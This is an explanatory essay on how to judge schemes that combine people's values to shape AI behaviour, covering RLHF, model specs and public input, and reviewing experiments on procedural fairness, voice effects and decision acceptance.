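# Fair Process and Good Outcomes: How to Judge Schemes That Combine Human Values for AI

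## What is being judged when people's values are combined for an AI model?

A value-aggregation scheme is a procedure that turns many people's views on how an artificial intelligence (AI) should behave into one set of rules, one reward signal or one model. AI developers use such schemes whenever they train a chatbot on human judgements, though they rarely call them that. Some also ask the public directly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide on how models such as ChatGPT should behave, and describes some changes the company then made to its rules.

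One can judge a scheme by its process, asking whether the right people had a rightful say, or by the AI behaviour it produces, asking whether that behaviour is good. The two judgements need not agree. In a field experiment in Indonesian villages, a vote on local projects sharply raised villagers' satisfaction, while the type of main project stayed the same.

### How people's judgements get into a model

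A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Predicting text well does not make its answers safe or useful, so developers use human judgement to train it further.

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer in comparisons. An annotator reads a question and two of the model's answers, then picks the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's behaviour, with learned models of preference. This is useful because most people can say which of two replies they would rather receive, even when nobody can write a formula for a good one, as with a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever.

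A reward model is a second model, which learns from the annotators' comparisons to score responses. Its scores then guide the chatbot's training, which, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, makes preferred answers more probable and disfavoured ones less so. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, give the usual formula:

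P(people prefer A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

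A constitution, or model spec, is a written statement of how an AI model should behave, which developers use to train or test it. Anthropic published a new one for its chatbot Claude in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on Claude's behavior. The company has Claude use the document to generate training material, including conversations where the document might be relevant, replies that follow it, and rankings of possible replies. This can replace some of the annotators' work. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests of how well models follow it.

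### Where a view can get lost

Seven stages lie between a person's opinion and a chatbot's answer: choosing whom to ask, setting the questions, collecting the answers, combining them, turning the result into rules or rewards, the developer deciding whether to adopt them, and training the chatbot. An invented participant, Ana, helps show how an opinion can be lost in these stages. She has epilepsy and wants chatbots to state medicine doses plainly to anyone who asks, because she once had a question about her tablets on a Sunday and could not reach a doctor. Most other people would rather the chatbot referred users to a pharmacist.

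Ana may never receive an invitation. If one adult in a hundred has her condition, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Researchers who use annotators often don't report how many they used. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and found that only 29 gave the number of annotators, which was usually below 100. In one of the 94, a 2022 paper on training the language model GPT-3, the researchers acknowledged that their method followed the preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's labellers and researchers.

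Once on the panel, Ana can answer only what the organisers ask. If they ask whether a chatbot should be "cautious" or "helpful" about health, she cannot say that on a Sunday night, stating the dose plainly is the cautious answer. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes similar narrowing in a project that trained an image generator on local people's wishes for public spaces. Participants offered 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. Mushkani accepts that some compression is unavoidable but objects to categories that the people affected have no power to reopen.

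The format in which people express their values also biases the result. When people compared that project's images in pairs, they often preferred neither, which might mean ambiguity, a balanced trade-off or a picture that showed too little. A forced choice would lose this information. Free discussion has other biases. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 deliberations in which AI agents argued over a budget on behalf of simulated people. The final budget came closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person told their agent to write longer messages or to be less cooperative.

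The organisers then combine the answers. Suppose Ana and 29 others prefer the reply with the dose, and 70 people prefer the referral to a pharmacist. A reward model fits this split with a single number, a lead of about 0.85 points for the referral. The number would be the same if all 100 people were undecided and each chose the referral seven times in ten. Training pushes the chatbot towards the higher score, and nobody could tell from the scores that a firm minority existed. An and Du describe a "hidden ballot" in the loss function, the formula that training minimises. The answers can be combined in other ways, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) notes that different methods will plausibly benefit different people.

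If the result is a written rule, someone has to draft it, and a phrase like "take care with doses" fits both Ana's view and its opposite. An and Du point out that a constitution is itself a collective choice, which leaves open whose principles go in and which give way when they conflict. Anthropic can also give Claude supplementary guidelines on particular matters, such as medical advice, so a public exercise that informed only the constitution could leave the dose question to staff.

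Then the developer decides. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad cross-functional group approves the final text. The procedure includes public feedback but doesn't require the group to follow it. Participants could in principle have stronger rights. Mushkani distinguishes between consultation, which lets people speak; delegated authority, which lets them make a defined decision; and a veto, which lets them stop a release.

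Even if Ana wins all of this and the spec tells the chatbot to give doses, the chatbot may not do so. OpenAI lists four reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec: training lags behind the text, training can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, no training covers every situation, and a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then fail in new situations. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* gives a similar warning.

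Participants usually see only the first few of these stages, so a questionnaire at the end of a workshop cannot detect losses in the later ones.

### Legitimacy, influence and quality

Procedural legitimacy is the standing a decision has because of how people made it, whatever its content. Judging whether a scheme has it requires a normative argument about who was entitled to a say and whether they got one. In *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, Ahn (2026) offers some typical tests, such as whether the decision-makers disclosed their criteria, took in the perspectives of the people concerned and allowed objections. Perceived legitimacy is how fair or rightful people say a process or decision is, and measuring it requires a survey. A process can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Panellists may rate a vote highly when an organiser has secretly miscounted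 it, and a rumour may lead people to give a scrupulous panel a poor rating.

Asking people whether a procedure is fair still matters. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) draws on research showing that people care about procedural fairness, and that their judgements of it affect their trust and willingness to comply. But ratings can rise for reasons that have little to do with what anyone is entitled to. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 181 people, some of whom explored an interactive display of other participants' experiences. The display raised perceived legitimacy, although all participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. It showed participants more of one another, but that is not evidence that they had more say over the decisions.

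Anthis and colleagues also ran a study in which 746 people tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget: joining a discussion themselves, sending an AI agent to speak for them, and briefing a single AI system. The agents closed 82% of the gap between the single system and direct discussion on reported fairness and 68% on satisfaction, but neither figure measures whether the budgets were sensible.

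Influence is the degree to which the decision would have differed had participants' input differed. Anthis and colleagues use a similarity score. A person and the group each divide 100% of a budget among four priorities, and the score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two splits. If someone wants a split of 70, 10, 10 and 10 and the group settles on 40, 20, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 60 and the score is 70. But if the group would have chosen 25 for each priority without this person, the score would have been 55 anyway, so the person's influence is 15 points. Someone who wanted exactly what the group was already going to choose scores 100 but may have had no influence. Because Anthis and colleagues assigned instructions at random, their experiment does show that an agent's style makes a difference, but the score alone cannot show how much any one person influenced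 the decision.

Outcome quality is how good the chosen behaviour is by a stated standard other than participants' feelings about the process. It differs from outcome favourability, which is whether a decision matches what a given person wanted. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats human preferences as evidence about alignment but not as its final standard. Medicine offers fairly clear standards other than preferences. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) want evaluators to judge a clinical recommendation by clinical outcomes that they specify in advance rather than by raters' satisfaction, partly because raters tend to reward agreement over correction. They admit that somebody must first choose which outcome counts, and that people can reasonably disagree about the goal. Theories of legitimacy also start to differ at this point.

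The table below takes patients' health as its standard. All four cases are invented.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair process** | A panel drawn by lot hears from patients and doctors, then votes that a chatbot should tell users with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before anything else. The developer adopts the rule, and more people reach hospital in time. | An equally well-run panel votes that the chatbot should never state a medicine dose. Parents who cannot reach a doctor at night start to guess, and some children get too much. |
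| **Unfair process** | Two managers write the chest-pain rule over lunch, consult nobody and announce it as the public's choice. It saves the same lives. | A supplement seller floods an online poll with fake accounts, and the chatbot begins to recommend the product in place of insulin. |

The two panels might well score equally on a satisfaction survey. An audit of patients' health would find no difference between the chest-pain panel and the two managers.

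### A distinction that alignment research has begun to draw

Much of the earlier alignment literature gives readers little basis for judging either the process or the result. Smart and colleagues started with four influential papers, ranked the papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them by citation count, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described "values", 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values a model should follow. Readers cannot check whether the right people had a say if a paper does not identify whose values it means, and they have no separate standard for judging the result if preference is the only measure of value.

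The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Two annotators read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined value, with a mean kappa of 0.22 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 would be perfect). Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but agreement across the fifteen questions in their table averages about 70%.

Several papers from 2026 are more explicit. Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism (diversity in what a system produces) from procedural pluralism (people's authority over categories, evidence and revision) and concludes that evaluators must assess them separately. The public-space project shows why, because people in its tests preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, even though majority voting had reduced their several criteria to one choice per pair.

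Kazeev and Phan distinguish the legitimacy of a process for making norms from the quality of the norms, noting that majorities have endorsed discriminatory ones. They would set minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no vote could lower. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), on systems in which several agents make decisions together, gives more weight to process. It argues that a standard of fairness imposed by outsiders risks looking illegitimate, so designers should ask whose preferences shaped the decision. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) doubts that real institutions can fully pass such a test, since differences in power, expertise and information give some people more influence than others. These papers disagree about how far a fair process can justify a result, a question that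 depends on distinguishing process from outcome.

Evaluators could judge a scheme by four measures. Satisfaction is how content participants say they are with the process or its result. Stability is how likely the scheme is to give the same result when organisers repeat it with new participants, wording, facilitators or software. Minority protection is what the scheme guarantees to groups that lose the vote. Resistance to manipulation is how little a participant or group can gain by misreporting its views. An and Du count the last two among the properties that people commonly want from alignment methods, but satisfaction is the easiest to measure because it requires only a questionnaire.

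## Can people feel better about a decision that has not changed?

*Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) reports a field experiment in 49 Indonesian villages that were preparing to apply for money from a national development programme. It is good evidence on this question because the villages that held a vote were chosen at random. Each village had to propose two small construction projects, such as a road, a water supply or an irrigation channel. The whole village chose one, called the general project, and its women chose the other.

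Thirty-two villages, chosen at random, selected projects in the programme's usual way, at meetings. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, but a typical meeting drew about 48 people, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. The other 17 villages held plebiscites, in which all adults could vote directly for a project. They voted in or near their own hamlet, one of the small settlements that make up a village, and the project with the most votes won. Turnout averaged 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

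The plebiscite replaced only the last step, the choice among nominated projects. In both groups, each hamlet first nominated one general project and one women's project, so the meetings and the voters chose from the same kind of list. In two of the three provinces, the hamlets drew up their lists before learning which villages would vote. In the third, North Sumatra, they learned this first, and the plebiscite villages proposed more roads and fewer water projects, possibly because people thought roads would win votes. Olken found very similar results in North Sumatra and the other two provinces, so the difference in lists probably doesn't explain much.

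### Similar projects, higher satisfaction

The plebiscites hardly affected the type of general project. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in plebiscite villages and 61% in meeting villages. Water and sanitation made up 12% and 13%, and irrigation 24% and 19%. Olken tested these differences jointly and got a p-value of 0.79 with every type of project included, and 0.87 with only the types on each village's list. A p-value of 0.79 means that if the procedure made no difference, chance would still produce gaps at least this large about four times in five.

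The villagers' opinions did differ. After the choice, interviewers surveyed about five people in each village. In plebiscite villages, the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes very much or somewhat was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit personally was 18 points higher. Overall satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. Approval of the president and of the village head did not change significantly, so the vote had not simply made people feel better about government.

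Olken also placed the four possible answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1. On the question about wishes, the plebiscites raised the average by 0.059. This effect is larger than it looks, because moving from one answer to the next adds a third of a point. If 21 people in 100 each moved up one answer, the average would rise by only 0.07.

That average covers both projects. For the general project, satisfaction rose by about 0.10 among both men and women. For the women's project, which only women could vote on, it rose by 0.071 among women and 0.010 among men. Satisfaction rose mainly among people who had gained a vote, as one would expect if the voting itself caused the increase.

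### How much did the projects explain?

The projects might still have suited people better in plebiscite villages, in ways that a comparison of types would miss. Olken checked this with statistical controls, which estimate how far apart the two groups would be if their projects had suited them equally well. The controls covered:

- the type of project
- whether it included construction in the respondent's own hamlet
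- whether it was the type the respondent had ranked first in an earlier survey
- whether it was both that type and in the respondent's hamlet
- whether it was the respondent's favourite on the village's list.

The effect of the plebiscite fell once the calculation included all of these, but it stayed well away from zero. If better projects were the whole explanation, it would have fallen to about zero.

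| Survey question | Effect of plebiscite | Effect with all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Did the choice match your wishes? | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Will the project benefit you personally? | 0.126 | 0.085 |
| Will you use it? | 0.106 | 0.081 |
| Was the chosen proposal fair? | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Does it match the people's aspirations? | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | 0.103 | 0.087 |

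About three quarters of the effect on the first question remains, and at least two thirds of the effect on each of the others. The estimates become less certain, though. With all controls in place, only the effects on answers about using the project and about the programme as a whole are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The other four are significant only at the 10% level.

Statistical controls are also weaker evidence than random assignment. They can adjust only for what the survey recorded, and this survey recorded whether a project was in someone's own hamlet but not how useful it would be to people in the next one. Respondents named their favourites on the list after the result, so some may have claimed to have preferred the winner all along.

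### What the vote did change

Plebiscites left the type of project unchanged but tended to put the general project in more central and less populous hamlets. Nearly everyone Olken interviewed would rather have had a second-best type of project in their own hamlet than their favourite type somewhere out of reach. Construction in a respondent's own hamlet raised the answer about wishes by 0.096, more than the plebiscite did, which suggests that outcome favourability weighs heavily. The experiment therefore shows that satisfaction can rise without a change in the type of project, but not that it can rise without any change in the decision.

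Even the finding about types is tentative, because only 17 villages held plebiscites, and one village choosing differently would have moved the percentages by about six points. A larger study might have detected a modest shift, although Olken argues that any shift would be far smaller than the effect on opinions.

Side deals could explain some of the satisfaction. One village head had planned to use his influence at the meeting to steer the project to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed in the next election for village head. When his village had to vote instead, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to back Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby for a road for them later. The project stayed the same, but people in Hamlet Four now had the promise of a road to be pleased about. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. But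 only two survey respondents reported being offered anything in return for their support, and Olken found no systematic evidence of such payments.

Better information may also have contributed. Plebiscites raised the share of people who could correctly name the type and location of the women's project by 25 percentage points. People who don't know what their village chose can't easily say that it matched their wishes. None of the controls account for this.

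The survey also measured opinions and intentions before any village had received money or built anything. The share of people who said they would contribute labour, money or food to the project was 17 percentage points higher in plebiscite villages, but nothing bound them to do so, and Olken treats the figure as suggestive. He also warns that satisfaction could fade if people vote year after year and the projects remain the same. The estimated effect also varied with village wealth. Perceived fairness rose by 0.128, about twice the average rise, in a village near the poor end of the sample, and by roughly zero in one near the rich end.

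The women's project raises a different problem, because the plebiscite seems to have changed the outcome in two ways. It moved projects to poorer hamlets, and it brought the types of project closer to the preferences of the village elite, though the statistical evidence for the second change is borderline. Roads and bridges, which richer villagers tended to favour, rose from 32% of choices to 47%. Olken suggests that better-off people had dominated the nominations in poor hamlets, so poor women who might have wanted something else voted for a road because it was at least nearby. Whether the overall result was an improvement may depend on whether one cares more about where public money goes or what it buys, and the women's higher satisfaction can't settle that.

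### Speaking after the decision is final

A village vote gives people a say, along with other things, such as news of the result and neighbours asking for support. Laboratory experiments can test the effect of having a say on its own. Researchers have repeatedly found that perceived fairness rises when people can state their views, even if they do not control the decision, and they call this the voice effect.

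MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, traces this research to the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker, who asked students in the 1970s to judge ways of resolving disputes. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value having a say because it improves their chances of a good result. Later psychologists, above all Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, argued that people also value it as a sign of their standing in the group, since an authority that listens politely treats them as full members. If people care only about results, a say that cannot change the decision should do nothing for them, whereas Lind and Tyler's explanation predicts that it can still matter to them.

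Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*. They gave 179 students a work task, and an experimenter set every student's goal at 10 schedules. Some students first heard a tentative, more demanding goal and gave their opinions before the experimenter settled on 10. The experimenter told others that the goal was 10 and that the decision was final, and only then invited them to comment. He or she listened and calmly repeated the decision. The remaining students had no chance to comment.

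Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it as fairer than those who never spoke did. Both groups of speakers also reported more control over the decision than the silent group. Comparing the students who spoke afterwards with those who never spoke isolates the effect of being heard, because both groups had the same goal and neither could change it. No student in any group influenced the goal, which was always 10 schedules, although the experimenter appeared to give way to those who spoke first.

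The 1990 experiment may not separate the effect of being heard from the effect of expecting influence as cleanly as its design suggests. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point out that people who speak after a decision often still think their words might have some effect. The higher ratings of control in the experiment fit this. Some students may have felt better because they mistakenly believed they had a chance of changing the goal, not because someone had listened to them.

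Hildreth and colleagues then measured such hopes directly. They asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would win five dollars. Some students could then explain in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that the experimenters would skip this step, and wrote about their home towns instead. Students who could argue their case rated their prospects about 0.65 of a standard deviation higher. But half of the students had to lose, so letting everyone argue could not improve everyone's actual prospects.

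In that experiment, however, students' expectations of winning had almost no correlation with how fair they thought the procedure was. Hildreth and colleagues concluded from two studies that these expectations explain only part of the voice effect, so people seem to value having a say only partly because it might help them get what they want.

*Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought a procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If this holds outside the laboratory, an organiser could raise fairness ratings by adding a comment box, even if few people used it.

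### When voice backfires

Asking people for their opinion can make them more satisfied with a decision, but it can also leave them angrier. The psychologist Robert Folger had ten-year-old boys work for a reward that a "manager", supposedly another boy of their age, then divided. Boys who received an unequal share were more satisfied if they could tell the manager how they wanted the reward divided. But Folger and his colleagues also described the opposite pattern, the "frustration effect", in which people who can see that a decision-maker has ignored what they said may resent the decision more than if nobody had asked them.

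MacCoun describes a Los Angeles City Council hearing at which members plainly paid no attention to a strip-club owner's lawyer. The council ruled against the owner, and an appeal court later held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. Companies that let customers vote on their plans run a similar risk. Customers infer promises the company never made, such as a promise not to suppress the result, and react badly if it does.

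The frustration effect and the 1990 experiment are compatible. The students who spoke after the decision had little reason to feel cheated, because they had been told before they spoke that it was final, the stakes were low, and the experimenter was kind about it. People who expect their words to matter risk greater disappointment, and the cardboard-box experiment suggests that an invitation to speak can create that expectation by itself.

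This means that a developer might be able to raise satisfaction by making it harder for participants to see what became of their views. Suppose a developer has already decided that its chatbot will refer questions about medicine doses to a pharmacist, and then invites Ana, the panellist with epilepsy, to a workshop. If the facilitators listen warmly to her story, she may go home pleased, believing that she helped shape the rule. If the developer then publishes the panel's recommendations beside the final text, she can see that it did not take her advice, and she may be less satisfied even though the process has become more honest.

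### The plaintiff's day in court

MacCoun warns that people with power can exploit this desire for fair treatment, and describes a judge who came close to doing so. The lawyers in a lawsuit had agreed on a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client would refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge put on his robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims staff more formal, so that fewer claims would be contested.

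Both cases resemble what the sociologist Erving Goffman called cooling the mark out. In a confidence trick, one of the swindlers may stay behind to console the victim so that he accepts his loss and goes home quietly. Goffman saw the same practice in the complaints departments of shops. An institution can offer people respectful attention instead of what they came for, and the attention is usually easier to provide.

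Some critics call the resulting satisfaction "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how institutions work against their interests. MacCoun is uneasy with the phrase because it suggests that scholars understand ordinary people's lives better than those people do. He proposes a more modest check: comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works. Researchers can find out whether participants think their comments changed a decision, and whether the comments did, without deciding what participants ought to want.

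By that check, the plaintiff's case depends on what she wanted and believed, which the story leaves out. If she wanted a judge to hear her and knew that the terms had already been offered, she got what she wanted and nobody deceived her. If the robe and the witness chair led her to think she was giving evidence that would affect the result, the judge misled her, though she could have been just as satisfied.

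### What a satisfaction score can measure

People may be more satisfied with one scheme than another because they had more influence or got a better result. They may also be more satisfied because they enjoyed taking part, understood the result better, heard a promise from a neighbour or were mistaken about their own power. We cannot tell from a satisfaction score which explanation is right, so the score is poor evidence of either influence or outcome quality. The same applies to the fairness ratings that Anthis and colleagues collected from people who sent an AI agent to argue for them. Those ratings could rise because the agents argued well, or because having an agent felt like having a say.

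Asking people directly about their influence doesn't solve the problem. The OECD's *Political voice, barriers to participation and implications for trust in government* (2026) examines how people in many countries perceive their ability to affect government decisions, and calls political voice a key driver of trust. Perceptions are the right measure for studying trust, but they don't establish actual influence. The students in the 1990 study reported more control over a goal that none of them could change. A developer therefore can't show that participants influenced its model by reporting that they felt influential.

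Survey results also depend on what people are asked. For *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*, Folger and Konovsky (1989) surveyed 217 employees of a factory in the United States. Employees' satisfaction with a pay rise was more closely related to whether they thought the amount was fair than to how their supervisor had decided it. Their trust in the supervisor and commitment to the company were more closely related to the procedure. The study was a survey, not an experiment, so it cannot establish causation. Still, an AI developer that asks "Are you satisfied with the rules?" may get different results from one that asks "Do you trust us to write them?", so a report that gives a single figure for satisfaction should include the question people answered.

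People's judgment of a procedure also depends on when they are asked. MacCoun cites a study in which people who did not yet know the outcome preferred procedures that promised them the best result. Once they knew it, they judged the procedure by how well they had been treated. Neither view is obviously the true one. The later view rests on experience, but people may have talked themselves into accepting what they could no longer change. A questionnaire at the end of a workshop records opinions at a third point, when participants have enjoyed the attention but don't yet know what came of it.

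Satisfaction still has some value, because being heard may be good for people in itself. Some of the best evidence comes from New Jersey, where in the 1980s the courts began sending small car-accident claims to arbitration, a short and informal hearing before a neutral third party. Officials hoped this would save time, but according to MacCoun, cases took longer because people who would once have settled privately now went to a hearing. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side as more important than winning or keeping costs down.

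Many of these people gave up a private settlement to have the hearing, so they were not just being polite when they answered the questionnaire. The hearing was also a real one, because the arbitrator could rule in their favour. A public exercise on AI can offer something similar if its organisers tell participants how much their views can still change the decision. Satisfaction is then a reasonable measure of one benefit of taking part.

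## Does a fair process make people accept results they dislike?

People can enjoy being heard and still refuse to accept a decision that goes against them. MacCoun warns that institutions can exploit the desire for fair treatment, but they gain little from this if the losers often keep resisting. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, cite his warning as an example of a view they dispute. They argue that governments can do little to win acceptance of a policy by changing how they decide on it, because acceptance depends mainly on whether people get the policy they want.

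Earlier research had rarely tested directly whether a fair process makes people accept results they dislike. In 2009 Esaiasson and colleagues reviewed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Most research also concerned decisions about one person, such as a building permit, rather than policies that affect everyone. A model spec is more like a policy, because the same text governs a chatbot's answers to all its users.

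### How a procedure could affect acceptance

Esaiasson and colleagues separate the actual procedure, such as a referendum or a decision by experts, from its perceived fairness. They also separate outcome favourability from acceptance, which is how willing people say they are to accept and comply with the decision. In one experiment, they asked travellers recruited at Gothenburg's central station to imagine that their municipality was deciding whether to ban religious symbols in schools. The 312 people in this comparison first said whether they wanted a ban. They then read who had decided, either local citizens in a referendum or expert administrators, and what the decision was. Finally, they rated the procedure's fairness and their own acceptance on seven-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1.

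The table shows the estimated strength of each path in that experiment. The last column shows how many of the 27 main experiments had a statistically significant effect for that path.

| Path | Station experiment | Significant in |
|---|---|---|
| A: actual procedure → perceived fairness | 0.285 | 19 of 27 |
| B: perceived fairness → acceptance | 0.378 | 27 of 27 |
| C: outcome favourability → perceived fairness | 0.196 | 25 of 27 |
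| D: outcome favourability → acceptance | 0.323 | 26 of 27 |
| E: actual procedure → acceptance, bypassing perceived fairness | −0.011 | 4 of 27 |

Holding a referendum had a total effect on acceptance of 0.097, the sum of an indirect effect through perceived fairness (0.285 × 0.378 = 0.108) and a direct effect of −0.011. Getting the preferred decision had a total effect of 0.397, the sum of an indirect effect through perceived fairness (0.196 × 0.378 = 0.074) and a direct effect of 0.323. On the original seven-point scale, the referendum raised acceptance by a little over half a point, and getting the preferred decision raised it by about 2.4 points.

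Path C is why a survey alone can mislead. People who dislike a decision tend to rate the procedure as less fair too, so fairness ratings and acceptance rise and fall together even when everyone has gone through the same procedure. Much of this pattern could come from winners giving high marks to everything, so an organiser can't conclude from the survey alone that a fairer procedure would lead more people to accept the decision.

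### Twenty-seven experiments and a begging ban

Eighteen of the 27 main experiments used vignettes, short imagined scenarios like the one at the station. The other nine were field experiments in Swedish high schools. The researchers gave each class real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. Students discussed the choice for about twenty minutes, and then each class used its randomly assigned procedure.

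Fifteen of the experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. The other twelve varied details, such as whether people voted in secret and whether they elected their representatives or drew them by lot.

The procedure had a significant total effect on acceptance in seven of the 27 experiments, while outcome favourability had a significant total effect in all 27. Esaiasson and colleagues describe the outcome effect as about twice as strong, but the difference between their estimates is much bigger. The unweighted averages are 0.04 for procedure and 0.33 for outcome, or about a quarter of a point and two points on the seven-point scale.

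The outcome mattered less in the classrooms, where the money was real, than in the vignettes, with average effects of 0.21 and 0.39 respectively. But the procedure also mattered less in the classrooms, with an average effect of 0.02.

Two of the classroom experiments tested the voice effect. When experts made the decision, letting students discuss it beforehand raised perceived fairness by 0.17 but acceptance by only 0.02, which was not significant. When the class was going to vote anyway, a discussion beforehand did not raise perceived fairness. Adding a comment session may therefore do little to make an exercise seem fairer if participants already have a vote.

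Blatant unfairness did reduce acceptance. In another classroom experiment, the experimenters sided with the option that had lost the first vote and forced some classes to vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 higher in the classes that did not have to revote, the largest effect of procedure in any of the nine field experiments. Most of the other experiments compared procedures that many people would consider respectable, so they are better evidence of what a decent authority can gain by improving its procedure than of what it can lose by cheating.

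Esaiasson and colleagues ran another vignette experiment to check whether their results held beyond teenagers and minor issues. They used 1,001 adults from a randomly recruited Swedish panel and a real controversy, whether a municipality should ban begging, which was decided either by referendum or by the local council. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance by 0.42. Holding a referendum raised acceptance by 0.02, which was not statistically significant, but it raised perceived fairness by 0.12.

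This last experiment, on begging, is stronger evidence than the count of 27 comparisons might suggest, because it has none of the problems that weaken those comparisons. The 27 came from only twelve rounds of data collection, and some reused the same participants. The field experiments involved 33 classes in all, and some comparisons used as few as six, so a null result in any one of them means little.

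The evidence for path B, from perceived fairness to acceptance, is weaker because the experiments did not randomly assign perceived fairness. Esaiasson and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not run in only one direction. For example, a student who has already decided to go along with the party might then judge the vote to have been fair. This does not affect the estimate of the procedure's total effect, which comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. However, the experiments measured what people said shortly after a decision, not whether they complied months later.

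### A better process than what?

Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, partly from the same data. They study the winner–loser gap, the difference in how fair a process seems to people who got the decision they wanted and to people who did not. They would judge participation by comparing it with the usual alternative, a decision by elected representatives, and asking which process losers consider fairer. They object to expecting a good process to close the gap, so that losers rate it as highly as winners do, because that expectation relies on an ideal of how citizens should behave.

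Their twelve experiments had 5,352 participants. Nine used data that Esaiasson and colleagues had collected, and three were new experiments in the Netherlands. In one of these, people watched an animated film about a plan to house 150 Syrian refugees in their municipality. In one version of the film, the mayor and councillors decided. In the other, 40 residents chosen by lot discussed the plan, and the municipality did what most of them wanted. The viewers were not among the 40, so the experiment tested whether people find a process fairer when other citizens take part. Most chatbot users would be in the same position, since few will ever sit on a developer's panel.

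People rated the participatory process as fairer in all twelve experiments, though one difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the refugee experiment, according to the appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?*, the citizen forum raised perceived fairness by 0.09 among both winners and losers. The gap between them stayed at 0.13, so the forum failed if the aim was to close that gap, but losers still thought it fairer than a decision by politicians.

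In the begging experiment, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.20 among losers and 0.06 among winners, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.19. This fits a line of research, described in Magalhães and Abril's *Favourable outcomes, procedural fairness, and political support*, in which people seem to care less about outcomes when procedures are fairer. But the narrowing was not typical of the twelve experiments. Esaiasson and colleagues also looked for a similar interaction between perceived fairness and outcome favourability, and found none.

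Most of the disagreement between the two papers arises because they measure different things. Werner and Marien report perceived fairness, while Esaiasson and colleagues focus mainly on acceptance. The table below averages the estimates in each group of experiments with equal weight.

| Experiments and measure | Effect of more participation | Effect of getting the preferred decision |
|---|---|---|
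| Werner and Marien's twelve: perceived fairness | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Esaiasson and colleagues' fifteen on direct votes: perceived fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| The same fifteen: acceptance | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The two papers report similar results for perceived fairness, which depends almost as much on participation as on winning. But only about 40% of a rise in perceived fairness carries over into acceptance, so a vote affects acceptance less than it affects perceived fairness. The outcome also affects acceptance directly.

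The two papers do conflict over what an authority should do. Esaiasson and colleagues think that a decent democratic authority facing a controversial decision probably has little to gain from improving its current arrangements. That follows if the authority wants losers to accept this particular decision. If it wants them to regard the process as fair, Werner and Marien's results suggest that it has a good deal to gain. Esaiasson and colleagues also allow that fair procedures may build trust in an authority over many decisions. An AI developer that plans to consult the public every year might reasonably care more about that trust than about how people receive any one rule, but these experiments did not follow people long enough to show whether trust grows.

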